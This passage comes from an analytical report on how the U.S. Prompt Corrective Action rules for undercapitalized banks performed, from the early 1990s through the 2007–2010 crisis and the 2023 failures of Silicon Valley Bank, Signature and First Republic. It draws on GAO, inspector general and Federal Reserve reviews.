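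Six of the 24 had needed no PCA action. One had miscalculated its ratios, for example, and another had missed a minimum by 0.01% for one quarter. Of the other 18, five were still open when GAO reported, and ten had merged or closed at no cost to the fund. The remaining three failed at a total cost of about $99 million, nearly all of it from Southern Pacific Bank.

One bank supervised by the Federal Reserve recovered quickly, going from significantly undercapitalized in March 2005 to well capitalized by September. Other cases lasted longer. Enterprise, a thrift, became undercapitalized in September 2001 and, except for one quarter, stayed that way until it merged in early 2003. The OTS changed its directive several times to allow more time for the merger.

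As in New England, PCA was rarely the first response. At least 15 of the 18 institutions were under informal or formal enforcement action before they became undercapitalized, and all 18 were on a regulator's watch list by the time they became undercapitalized. GAO did not examine whether the earlier actions had worked. It also chose the 24 to cover every regulator and tier, so its results may not hold for all 157.

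For the costliest failures, GAO used the material loss reviews that inspectors general had to write when a failure cost the fund more than $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. Regulators had used PCA in 14 such cases from 1992 to 2005, and the inspectors general judged that regulators had used it properly in 12.

This is a weaker endorsement than it appears, because proper use meant taking the required steps once reported capital had fallen. At Connecticut Bank of Commerce, the discovery of a fraud in April 2002 wiped out the bank's capital at once. The FDIC ordered the dismissal of its chairman and president on June 25, and the state closed the bank the next day. The FDIC had complied with section 38, but the law's early steps could do little good once the capital was gone.

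### The early warning at Superior Bank

The Treasury's inspector general faulted two cases, those of Keystone and the thrift Superior. Both institutions lent to people with poor credit histories and overstated their capital.

Superior overstated its capital by overvaluing its residual assets, which were claims on the income left over from pools of loans. The value of a residual depends on a forecast of loan losses. Suppose a pool of $500 million in loans pays 11% interest a year for four years, and investors are due 7%. That leaves $20 million a year to absorb losses. If the thrift forecasts losses of $10 million a year, it expects to keep the other $10 million and can record a residual of about $40 million, ignoring the time value of money. If losses turn out to be $17.5 million a year, the residual is worth only $10 million. For a thrift with $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in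 capital, the correction would cut the leverage ratio from 6% to 3.1%, taking the thrift from well capitalized to undercapitalized.

The inspector general traced Superior's 2001 failure to weaknesses that went as far back as 1993, including rapid growth in a risky new business, poor risk management and unreliable estimates of loan losses. Examiners had known of problems for eight years, but Superior's managers did not respond to supervisors' concerns. As long as the OTS accepted the reported figures, Superior met its capital requirements, so none of the mandatory steps applied. According to GAO, the inspector general concluded that PCA's value as an early intervention tool depends as much on supervisors finding problems in time as on capital.

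A correct capital figure would have started the steps sooner at Superior. Keystone broke the restrictions once they applied, so a correct figure was not enough there. Investigators were looking into allegations of fraud at Keystone when it closed.

### A scheme untested by a crisis

No bank or thrift failed between June 2004 and January 2007. By then one could reasonably expect regulators to take the prescribed steps against a handful of weak banks, and weak banks to try to stay out of the lower tiers. The Federal Reserve told GAO that PCA had generally worked well in the "relatively few" cases where it applied, and that the mandatory steps might give banks a powerful incentive to keep their capital strong.

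Nobody could yet know whether the scheme would limit losses when hundreds of banks weakened together. Mergers had resolved many of the cases GAO studied, but healthy buyers are scarcer in a recession. Bad loans also build up faster then, so a late signal leads to larger losses. GAO's report listed two growing risks, new kinds of home mortgage and heavy concentrations of commercial property loans at some banks.

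## Did the steps limit losses in the bank failures of 2007 to 2010?

PCA soon faced its first real test, from the property lending that GAO had flagged as a growing risk. According to GAO, three banks and thrifts failed in 2007, 25 in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Many economists had expected the 1991 Act to bring far lower loss rates, or even no losses, according to a passage quoted in *An Excursion-Theoretic Approach to Regulator's Bank Reorganization Problem* (2013).

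### What happened to banks in the lower tiers

In 2006 and 2007, an average of fewer than ten banks were in the three lower tiers each quarter. By the end of 2009 there were 222. GAO counted 569 banks that spent at least one quarter in those tiers between January 2006 and September 2010, and recorded each bank's status at the end of that period.

| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks |
| --- | --- |
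| Failed | 270 |
| Open, undercapitalized and on the problem bank list | 170 |
| Open and on the problem bank list, but no longer undercapitalized | 51 |
| Open and undercapitalized, but not on the list | 2 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, many through mergers | 46 |
| Open, not undercapitalized and not on the list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without first entering the lower tiers, bringing total failures to 295. Of the 299 banks that had entered those tiers and not failed, 223 were still in trouble and only 30 had clearly recovered.

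Many of these cases were unresolved, because a bank that became undercapitalized in the summer of 2010 had little time to fail or recover by September. The inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve allowed more time. They checked the status of the 489 banks that had been undercapitalized at some point between January 2006 and March 2010 as of the end of 2010. By then 291 had failed, or 60%, compared with 47% in GAO's count. Another 116 were problem banks, and the remaining 82 were neither.

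### How quickly capital ran out

Few weakening banks moved down tier by tier, as Congress had expected them to, with time at each level for the steps to work. The inspectors general looked at 108 banks that had entered the lower tiers and had a material loss review. Only 22 had passed through all three lower tiers, while 45 appeared in just one, including 20 that dropped from the top two tiers straight to critically undercapitalized.

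In a sample of 185 failures, the median bank closed two quarters after becoming undercapitalized. More than half of that time could pass before the regulator ruled on the bank's capital restoration plan.

One reason was the speed of the property slump. The head of the OCC said in July 2010 that nearly all of the 45 national banks that had failed since January 2008 were well above the threshold for the top capital tier a year before they failed. But part of the sudden fall in capital came from banks recording old losses late. Between 2008 and November 2010, 43% of FDIC-supervised banks with a composite CAMELS rating of 4, and 50% of those rated 5, had to make material corrections to their Call Reports. Examiners prompted most of these corrections, which generally lowered the banks' capital.

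Regulators carried out the last step. Of 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized, they closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. This is the clearest sign that the law changed what regulators did, since regulators in the 1980s had kept insolvent thrifts open for years. The inspectors general also credited PCA with stopping dividends and limiting growth and risky funding at weak banks.

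However, the limits on funding did not cover every source. Main Street Bank, which failed in 2008, had lost access to brokered deposits and was under an FDIC cease-and-desist order, but it could still borrow from a Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender. These lenders take collateral, so they are repaid before the FDIC. If their loans replace uninsured deposits, the FDIC's insurance fund loses more.

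### Losses with and without the steps

All 270 banks that failed after entering the lower tiers cost the fund money. GAO compared them with the 25 that failed without entering those tiers.

| | Entered the lower tiers first | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed banks | 270 | 25 |
| Median loss to the fund, as a share of assets | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean loss to the fund, as a share of assets | 28.0% | 25.6% |
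| Median assets before failure | $263 million | $372 million |

Banks that had gone through the PCA steps had slightly lower median losses than banks that had not, but slightly higher mean losses. GAO then adjusted for the banks' holdings of securities, their bad loans and their deposits, all of which affect what a failure costs. After that adjustment, banks that had gone through the steps had losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower. For a bank with $956 million in assets, the average for this group, that would save the fund roughly $10 million to $30 million.

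The difference was not statistically significant. GAO's most favorable estimate was a reduction of 3.2 points, but its margin of error ran from a reduction of about 8 points to an increase of about 2. With only 25 banks on one side, the comparison could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

Even a precise estimate would not show what losses would have been without the law, because the 25 banks were subject to it too. They knew about the tiers and may have held more capital to stay out of them. If the law made both groups safer, comparing them would miss that benefit.

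The 25 also tended to fail differently. Regulators told GAO that early in the crisis, banks that suddenly ran short of cash often closed before their capital fell low enough to trigger the steps. These banks may have had more capital than the others but fewer securities they could sell quickly, or more deposits that customers were likely to withdraw. GAO's adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but probably not all.

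The comparison also leaves out every bank that survived. Suppose ten banks of equal size get into trouble and, without PCA, all fail. Six cost the fund 10% of their assets and four cost it 30%. Now suppose PCA pushes the six banks with smaller losses to raise capital or merge, and reduces the loss at each of the other four to 28%. The average loss at failed banks rises from 18% to 28%, although the fund's total loss falls by more than a third. Some of the 46 banks that dissolved at little or no cost may have been successes of this kind, though some would probably have found a buyer anyway.

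### Early warnings and late orders

Regulators had usually noticed trouble well before a bank failed. GAO examined 252 banks supervised by the FDIC, the OCC or the Federal Reserve that failed between January 2008 and September 2010. Of these, 82.5% had been on a watch list or review list in the two years before failure, with a median of 631 days from listing to failure. Examiners had also flagged problems at 76% of 292 failed banks by giving them a 3 for at least one part of the CAMELS rating, typically about 15 months before they closed.

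The composite rating was less useful as an early signal, because 65% of the failed banks skipped the 3 rating, for example by going directly from 2 to 4. Most banks with ratings bad enough to make them problem banks did not fail, although regulators' intervention may have saved some. The inspectors general found 679 problem banks that never became undercapitalized during the review period, and only 25 of these had failed by the end of 2010.

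Regulators responded to the warnings in different ways. GAO used loss reviews and similar reports on 136 failed banks to look for the first enforcement action against each bank, informal or formal, other than PCA.

| First enforcement action came | Failed January 2008 to June 2009 | Failed later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days or less before failure | 28% | 8% |
| 180 days or less before failure | 50% | 22% |

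So half of the banks that failed early in the crisis had received no formal or informal enforcement action until their last six months. The improvement after June 2009 may mean that regulators had learned to move faster. But they also had more time between the start of the crisis and the later failures.

One bank in GAO's case studies went onto a watch list at the end of December 2007. Its composite rating fell from 2 to 4 a year later, and its regulator took the first enforcement action on June 30, 2009. The bank was undercapitalized three months later, and it eventually failed. At Omni Bank, an examiner recommended formal action in February 2008, but the OCC did not take it until October. The OCC said it needed the time to build its legal case. The Treasury's inspector general thought the OCC had been too slow and estimated that this delayed PCA by six months.

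PCA often started late. Of the 270 banks that entered the lower tiers and then failed, 69 were already significantly undercapitalized when the steps first applied, and 39 were critically undercapitalized. For these 108 banks, the milder restrictions designed for the third tier were never applied on their own.

The inspectors general gave a more favorable account of enforcement. In their sample of undercapitalized banks, 86% had a formal enforcement action in place, and in most cases regulators had imposed it before the bank became undercapitalized. This is compatible with GAO's figures, because if regulators issue an order just before a bank becomes undercapitalized and the bank fails two quarters later, the order precedes the failure by only about six months.

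The inspectors general also agreed that many of these orders should have come sooner. Regulators usually acted before a bank's capital ran short but after its finances had begun to decline. As in the 1980s, they found it hard to restrain risky lending while it was profitable. An examiner who objected to a bank's construction loans in 2006 had to make the case despite the bank's high reported earnings and top-tier capital ratio.

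The Federal Reserve told GAO in a letter that it had not used enforcement actions inconsistently, but acknowledged that early warning signs "did not always result in appropriate and timely supervisory actions". *Failing Banks* (2025) argues that because weak fundamentals make failures predictable, regulators should actively use PCA measures such as limits on dividends and on less stable funding at poorly capitalized banks. In 2008, however, regulators had predictions and often waited anyway, which suggests that predicting failures is only part of the difficulty.

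### Were losses lower than in the 1980s?

Comparing the crisis with an earlier one, before the law existed, avoids one problem with GAO's comparison. In *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015) compared 998 commercial bank failures from 1986 to 1992 with 403 from 2007 to 2013. As a share of the failed banks' assets minus any remaining book capital, the FDIC's losses rose from about 14% in the first period to about 24% in the second.

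This happened even though regulators closed banks earlier, as measured by capital, the law's own yardstick. In the quarter before failure, capital averaged about −1.5% of assets in the first period and about 1.5% in the second. PCA had therefore worked roughly as Congress intended, but an extra 3 percentage points of capital could not cover the gap between the book value of a failed bank's assets and the amount they would bring in.

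Balla and colleagues put the market value of a failed bank's assets during a crisis at typically 75% to 85% of book value. A bank that reports assets of 100 and capital of 1.5 owes 98.5, so it falls short by 13.5 if its assets are worth 85 and by 23.5 if they are worth 75. To avoid any loss, a regulator would have had to close the bank when its reported capital was still 15% to 25% of assets, far above the level at which a bank counts as well capitalized. In a summary of the study, the Richmond Fed said the limits of PCA's accounting triggers may be one reason higher capital did not contain losses.

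Accounting choices probably contributed to this gap. Balla and colleagues found more failures and higher losses in both crises among banks that had recorded a lot of interest they had not yet received. Sometimes this only reflects loans with infrequent payments. But a bank can also keep recording interest on a loan that the borrower is unlikely to repay, which makes its profits and capital look better.

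Their results for the number of failures are more favorable to the reforms. They built a statistical model from established small and medium-sized banks, using each bank's condition just before the crisis and later changes in unemployment and house prices in its state. They then estimated how many banks would have failed if the banks of one period had faced the economy of the other.

| | Economy of 1986–1992 | Economy of 2007–2013 |
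| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks as they were in 1985 | 5.7% failed | 11.6% would have failed |
| Banks as they were in 2006 | 1.4% to 3.3% would have failed | 4.7% failed |

The bottom row gives a range because the result depends on which period's estimates are used. Either way, banks in 2006 were better able to withstand a crisis than banks in 1985, even though they had put much more of their money into construction and land development. This was mainly because they held more capital, which averaged about 11% of assets in 2006 and 8.5% in 1985. In the model, raising every bank's capital by 2.5 percentage points in 1985 would have cut the failure rate in the first crisis from 5.7% to 3.6%.

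The same exercise could not explain the higher losses. If the banks that failed in the later crisis had faced the milder economy of 1986 to 1992, the model still predicts losses of about 30%, close to the actual average of 28.6%. Giving those banks the balance sheets of 1985 makes the predicted losses even higher. Balla and colleagues suggest that weak demand for failed banks' assets may have contributed, but they had no data to test this.

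The rise from 14% to 24% does not measure the effect of PCA. In the later crisis, the government gave banks extraordinary help and Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. Both may have changed the number of failures and the share of losses that fell on the FDIC. The loss figures were also estimates, because by April 2014 the FDIC had finished winding up only 21 of the 510 banks that had failed since 2007. It is unclear how much of the extra capital was due to PCA, since the Basel rules and years of high profits also raised it.

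The cost of closing banks late is even harder to isolate. Closing a bank a year earlier saves the fund what the bank would have lost that year, but it doesn't recover earlier losses, such as those on a half-built housing development that has already lost half its value. Cole and White, whose 2012 study Balla and colleagues cite, found that commercial property lending, especially for construction, was a strong early predictor of the failures of 2009. If many of the losses came from loans made before 2007, even prompt closure in 2008 would have left the fund with large losses. Restricting those loans when banks were making them might have saved more, but the banks' capital was then too high to trigger PCA.

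The evaluations reach different conclusions largely because they use different criteria. GAO examined what failed banks cost the fund and concluded that PCA had not achieved a principal goal. The inspectors general also reported heavy losses, with higher loss rates than in the 1980s, but gave regulators credit for following section 38. Balla and colleagues counted failures across the whole industry as well as losses, and so found a possible benefit that a study of failed banks alone could not detect.

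### The regulators' defense

Regulators accepted that PCA started late but defended it as a backstop to their other powers. The FDIC told GAO that it was hard to say how large the losses would have been without PCA in the worst financial and property crisis since the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve said that few troubled banks recovered mainly because capital was hard to raise in those years, and that more had found investors or merger partners as conditions improved.

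They also pointed to the orderly sale of failed banks. Because of the 90-day deadline, the FDIC knows in advance that a failure is likely, so its staff and potential buyers have time to inspect the bank's loans. FDIC officials said this led to higher bids. The agency sold 254 of the 270 banks that failed after going through the steps and paid depositors directly at the other 16.

The argument is plausible, because a buyer who cannot inspect a loan will assume the worst about it. But the effect of advance notice on the fund is uncertain. If notice raised bids substantially, banks that closed without it should have cost the fund noticeably more, but GAO found no statistically significant difference. Notice also could not create buyers. In 2008 the FDIC's valuations of failed banks were too high to attract bidders, so it began promising buyers that it would share future losses on the worst assets.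 About three-quarters of that year's resolutions included such a promise.

PCA also gave state officials a legal procedure to follow when closing banks. A state regulator who closes a local bank often faces strong pressure to give it more time, and few had closed one since the early 1990s. A federal deadline lets the regulator answer that the law leaves little choice. The record of closures within 90 days is better evidence for this benefit than any of the loss figures.

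FDIC officials said that, to avoid the mandatory steps, banks often hold more capital than the thresholds require. This extra capital could matter because higher capital prevented failures in Balla and colleagues' model.

GAO's survey of 29 regulators, researchers and bankers found similarly mixed views. Of the 28 who answered these questions, 27 said PCA gives banks a reason to avoid or fix a shortage of capital, but only 16 said it makes them less likely to fail. Twenty-two said it works less well under severe economic stress. The respondents were not a random sample, and about half worked for regulators.

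### Did the steps deepen the downturn?

Critics also argue that PCA is procyclical, meaning it amplifies the ups and downs of the economy. One industry group told GAO that PCA makes banks preserve their capital cushions in a recession, when they should be able to draw on them.

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and capital of $50 million, then loses $15 million. Its leverage ratio falls to about 3.6%, below the 4% line. It can get back to 4% by raising about $4.6 million in new capital. If no investor is willing, it can shrink its assets by $110 million, by selling loans or not replacing those that are repaid. One bank can do this with little effect on others, but if hundreds do it at once, borrowers lose credit and property prices may fall further, which causes new losses at other banks.

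PCA may also deter investors who could save a troubled bank. Some people told GAO that investors hesitate to put money into such a bank because a closure would wipe out their stake. The threat of closure is supposed to make owners raise capital early, but it makes new shares harder to sell once the bank is close to the closure threshold.

Leniency is risky because a weak bank that is free to use up its remaining capital may gamble it on a recovery, as many thrifts did in the 1980s. The restrictions on undercapitalized banks also probably had only a modest direct effect on the nation's lending, since they reached only 6% of insured institutions between January 2006 and March 2010, and those that failed were mostly small. Banks just above the thresholds may have cut lending to stay above them, but that effect would be much harder to measure.

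The objection is a better argument against raising the thresholds during a slump than against having them at all. A bank that builds up capital in good years can absorb more losses before it has to shrink. The Federal Reserve warned GAO that some of the proposed changes to PCA could restrict lending too much.

### Why the largest banks were treated differently

Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital was more likely than a small one to get financial help or extra time. The record of 2008 and 2009 solidly supports this complaint. Officials used the systemic-risk exception to help Citigroup and its banks, and Citibank received protection against losses on its assets. They developed similar protection for Bank of America in early 2009 but never used it. The Treasury also invested in many banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and the FDIC guaranteed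 some bank debts and deposits.

Section 38 has no exemption for large banks. But a bank's tier depends on its capital, so a government can keep a bank out of the lower tiers by providing new capital or agreeing to bear some of the bank's losses. Small banks also benefited from some government support programs, but officials arranged individual rescues only for institutions whose failure they thought might damage the whole system.

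They reasoned that such a failure would have imposed large losses on creditors and threatened confidence in other banks. Closing a bank with $200 million in assets over a weekend carries little such risk. But if creditors expect a very large bank to be rescued, it can borrow more cheaply to take risks, and PCA was meant to reduce this kind of moral hazard.

The rescues also distort the evidence on losses. GAO left out 13 institutions that received assistance and stayed open, and Balla and colleagues excluded banks with more than $50 billion in assets from their model. Both sets of results therefore apply mainly to small and medium-sized banks. The largest failure, that of the thrift Washington Mutual, adds little evidence about large banks because it was one of the 25 institutions that closed without first entering the lower tiers.

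## Why did the steps not start at the large banks that failed in 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within eight weeks of one another in the spring of 2023. All three were well capitalized, so section 38 required almost nothing of them or their regulators.

| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets at the end of 2022 | $209 billion | $110 billion | $213 billion |
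| Deposits at the end of 2022 | $175 billion | $89 billion | $176 billion |
| Reported tier | Well capitalized | Well capitalized | Well capitalized |
| Typical depositors | Technology start-ups and their investors | Businesses, including digital asset firms | Wealthy households |
| Main federal regulator | Federal Reserve | FDIC | FDIC |
| Closed | March 10, 2023 | March 12, 2023 | May 1, 2023 |
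| Estimated loss to the fund | $16.1 billion (May 2023) | $2.5 billion (March 2023) | $15.6 billion (June 2023) |

Most of the figures for SVB and Signature come from a 2024 GAO review. Those for First Republic come from *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023), by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The three failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $34.2 billion, more than half of what 325 failures cost it from 2007 to 2010.

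### The losses that SVB's capital left out

SVB served start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. As these firms raised more money, the bank's deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion by March 2022. SVB put much of this money into long-term Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. These bonds carried almost no risk of default, but they locked in the low interest rates of the time.

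At the end of 2022 SVB held about $91 billion of bonds classified as held to maturity, which kept them on its books at roughly cost. Their average duration was 6.2 years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. At that duration, bonds lose roughly 6.2% of their market value for each percentage point that yields rise. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the unrealized loss on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. SVB's reported equity was then $15.5 billion.

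| Value of the held-to-maturity bonds | Equity ($bn) | Assets ($bn) | Equity as a share of assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, as reported | 15.5 | 209 | 7.4% |
| Market value | 0.3 | 194 | 0.2% |
| Market value, with full tax relief on the loss | 3.5 | 197 | 1.8% |

The last row assumes that SVB would later have earned enough profit to deduct the whole loss at the 21% federal tax rate. Even then, its equity would have been below 2% of assets, the threshold for being critically undercapitalized. The reported $15.5 billion already reflected another $2.5 billion of losses on bonds that SVB classified as available for sale.

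This calculation may be too harsh, because deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise. If new bonds yield 4%, a bank can earn that 4% on a deposit that pays nothing for as long as the customer stays. SVB's managers assumed their customers were loyal. But about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, and by late 2022 customers were already moving money into accounts that paid interest.

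None of these losses affected SVB's tier, because SVB had also opted to leave losses on its available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital. Its bonds also had low risk weights, so its parent group reported a common equity Tier 1 ratio of 12%, compared with an average of 10% at other large banking groups. Counting the losses on available-for-sale bonds would have lowered the ratio by 1.7 percentage points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023). SVB would still have been well capitalized, because about 85% of its losses were on held-to-maturity bonds.

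If section 38 had counted all of SVB's losses, which came to 110% of its capital by the end of September 2022, the bank would have become critically undercapitalized when its Call Report was due on October 30. The 90-day deadline for closing it would have run out on January 28, 2023, six weeks before it failed. But news that SVB was in the lowest tier would probably have started a run in the fall. The rule might have helped more by discouraging SVB earlier from buying so many long-term bonds.

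Banks publish these losses every quarter. Yet on March 1, 2023, only one of the 24 stock analysts covering SVB's parent recommended selling its shares. SVB's funding was more unusual than its losses. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found 10% of banks had larger unrealized losses for their size than SVB and 10% had less capital, but only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits.

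### A run measured in hours

SVB's deposits shrank through 2022 as start-ups spent their cash and raised less money. In March 2023 its parent tried to repair its finances, but the attempt alarmed its customers.

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 8 | SVB's parent announces that it has sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wants to raise $2.25 billion in capital. The owner of Silvergate Bank, also in California, announces that it will wind the bank down |
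| March 9 | Customers ask for about $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's deposits |
| Evening of March 9 to morning of March 10 | SVB tells supervisors that it expects to lose over $100 billion more on March 10 |
| Morning of March 10 | California's bank regulator closes SVB and appoints the FDIC as receiver |

The withdrawals on March 9 and those expected the next day came to about 85% of SVB's deposits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days, and Wachovia lost about $10 billion over 8 days. On March 9, SVB's customers asked for money more than thirty times as fast as customers of either bank had. Many of them belonged to the same circle of investors and start-ups, and alarm spread through social media.

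SVB could not turn its bonds into cash quickly enough. Selling some of its held-to-maturity bonds would generally have forced it to revalue all of them at market prices. It could have borrowed against bonds at the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks short of cash, but it had not tested this in 2022 and lacked the necessary collateral arrangements. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but might have made its failure more orderly.

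The PCA rules work on a much slower timetable than SVB's collapse. If the Federal Reserve had declared SVB undercapitalized on March 8, SVB's capital restoration plan would generally have been due on April 22, six weeks after the bank closed.

PCA's slow timetable mattered less for SVB's closure, which uninsured depositors forced within two days, than for the bank's earlier growth. PCA limits growth only at undercapitalized banks, so it came too late to restrain SVB, whose assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021.

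### What SVB's supervisors knew

The Federal Reserve could have acted against SVB regardless of its capital level, and examiners had been recording weaknesses for years. In an examination that began in October 2018, they found that SVB depended on venture capital and private equity firms whose deposits came and went in large, irregular amounts. They told SVB to manage this risk better, but still gave it the best rating for liquidity because it had plenty of cash.

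| Examination report or ratings letter | Composite | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These ratings mattered because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC usually take enforcement action only when a bank's composite rating is 3 or worse. SVB did not receive a 3 until seven months before it failed.

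Supervision of SVB became lighter as the bank grew. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve paused on-site work at midsize banks, judged SVB to be low risk and canceled five planned examinations. The hours it scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, while the bank's assets more than doubled. In February 2021 examiners told SVB's managers that they were pursuing an enforcement action over weak information technology. They also considered lowering the bank's management rating, but they neither took the enforcement action nor lowered the rating.

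SVB's rapid growth then moved it to the program for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The new team soon found serious faults, including poorly designed liquidity stress tests, and issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021. It also proposed lower ratings, but Federal Reserve officials put off the decision for six months to collect more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The downgrade in August 2022 was SVB's first since at least 2017.

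In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff, who were separate from SVB's examiners, saw the danger from rising interest rates. They listed SVB's parent among the institutions with the largest unrealized losses and warned that such institutions might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors left. The Federal Reserve OIG found that SVB's examiners did not shift their attention to this risk. In an August letter, the examiners treated the bank's large holdings of government bonds as a source of safety, and they issued their first formal finding on interest rate risk in November. On February 14, 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on banks with large unrealized losses and used SVB as an example.

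After the August downgrade, supervisors planned an informal memorandum of understanding. After more than seven months of preparation, it was still a draft on the day SVB closed. The California DFPI, which supervised SVB jointly with the Federal Reserve, has released a copy (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 2023).

Even if the memorandum had been issued promptly, it might have come too late. It dealt mainly with board oversight, risk management and internal audit. At the end of 2021, SVB could have sold or hedged its held-to-maturity bonds at a loss of about $1.3 billion. It then removed its hedges against rising rates because its managers expected rates to fall. By September 2022 its unrealized losses exceeded its capital, and better board oversight could not have undone them.

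Reclassifying SVB under section 38(g) would not have helped much either, because it would mainly have restricted brokered deposits, and SVB got most of its deposits directly from clients. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had not used section 39 to escalate concerns about banks, and the FDIC had done so only three times since January 2018.

### The FDIC's delay at Signature

The FDIC was also slow to act at Signature, which more than doubled in size from 2019 to 2021. In 2018 it first told the bank to improve its liquidity stress tests and its plan for emergency funding, and those recommendations were still open when the bank failed. In the 2019 examination cycle, it lowered Signature's liquidity rating from 2 to 3. It took no enforcement action until March 11, 2023, the day before New York's regulator closed the bank.

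Both banks were slow to fix the problems their regulators raised, and the regulators seldom did more than repeat their concerns. GAO checked 16 concerns that the Federal Reserve had sent to SVB and 69 that the FDIC had sent to Signature. All 85 clearly described what was wrong or what the bank had to correct, and nearly all explained why it mattered, so poor communication does not explain the delay at either bank.

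### Rules, culture or staffing?

In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers first, then its own supervisors, and then changes in the rules. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. The Federal Reserve also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Some requirements then had long transition periods, so SVB would not have had its first official stress test until 2024.

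The Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. This is good evidence that the rule changes weakened an early warning. It is less clear that the old rules would have saved the bank, because the liquidity requirement assumed that a bank would lose only part of its uninsured deposits over 30 days. A bank that just met the requirement could not have paid out 85% of its deposits in two days.

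Most of the evidence about culture comes from interviews. Federal Reserve staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing a bank. No formal policy required this, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the effect of this pressure on SVB was hard to judge. Supervisors also sought agreement between the San Francisco Reserve Bank and the Board in Washington before changing a rating, even where the Reserve Bank had the authority to decide.

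Staffing was tight as well. From 2016 to 2022, the banking industry's assets grew 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank 3%. But the team supervising SVB grew from about eight people to 20 after the bank joined the large-bank program, and the long delay over the memorandum came later. A shortage of examiners therefore explains the light supervision of 2018 to 2020 better than the hesitation of 2022.

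Critics doubted the emphasis on the 2018 law. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the think tank American Action Forum, pointed out that the review blamed the law instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to concentrate on the main financial risks, and that tougher rules alone would not help.

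The Federal Reserve's published list of SVB's open findings gives this second criticism some support. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Thirteen were about information technology, data or cybersecurity, six were about liquidity, and only one was about interest rate risk. These counts are a rough guide to examiners' priorities, since some findings matter much more than others, but the imbalance is striking at a bank that failed because of its bonds and deposits.

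The Federal Reserve OIG put more weight on how supervisors did their work. It found that the regional team did not change its approach as SVB grew, that the handover to the large-bank team went badly, and that examiners should have looked much harder at interest rate risk. It described several occasions when examiners could have lowered a rating or taken stronger action. Like the Federal Reserve, it also mentioned the 2018 changes, the pandemic pause, too few examiners and too little experience with large banks.

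GAO traced the delay partly to the Federal Reserve's written procedures. They list ten factors that examiners should consider before escalating a concern, such as the number of open findings, but do not specify how many findings are too many. Officials replied that precise criteria would limit examiners' ability to respond to each bank's circumstances, though the Federal Reserve agreed to clarify the procedures. Vague procedures are probably not the whole explanation, because the examiners GAO interviewed generally found them clear and easy to apply, yet did not escalate their concerns in time.

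All these judgments benefit from hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review acknowledges. The review's staff knew which of SVB's problems had proved fatal, whereas examiners in 2021 had to choose among dozens at a profitable bank. The staff also had less than seven weeks to do the work.

Signature's federal regulator was the FDIC, so the Federal Reserve's handover between teams and its search for agreement with Washington cannot explain why liquidity concerns there went unresolved for five years. GAO had also found regulators waiting for capital to fall at the banks it studied in 1991, long before the 2018 law. The changes in rules and culture probably made the delay at SVB worse, but regulators were already reluctant to act against banks that reported good capital.

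### Could earlier action have saved First Republic?

First Republic attracted wealthy customers with favorable loans, many of them low-interest mortgages, and relied heavily on their uninsured deposits. As interest rates rose, the market value of its loans fell. The FDIC OIG attributes the failure to contagion from the collapse of other banks, which led First Republic's depositors to run. The bank could not raise enough cash against its loans to recover.

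First Republic lasted seven weeks after SVB failed, still a short time by the standards of section 38. Its first quarterly report to cover the run was due 30 days after March 31, just as California's regulator was closing it. That report would not have counted a fall in the market value of the bank's loans caused by interest rates alone.

Cotton & Company, the accounting firm that carried out the inspector general's review, found that the FDIC had missed chances to lower First Republic's ratings and take other action earlier. Earlier action probably would not have saved the bank, because the run began after other banks had failed, and a lower rating for First Republic would not have prevented those failures. The FDIC had followed its own policies in assessing the bank's uninsured deposits, but Cotton concluded that the size and speed of the withdrawals were reason to re-examine the assumptions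 behind those policies.

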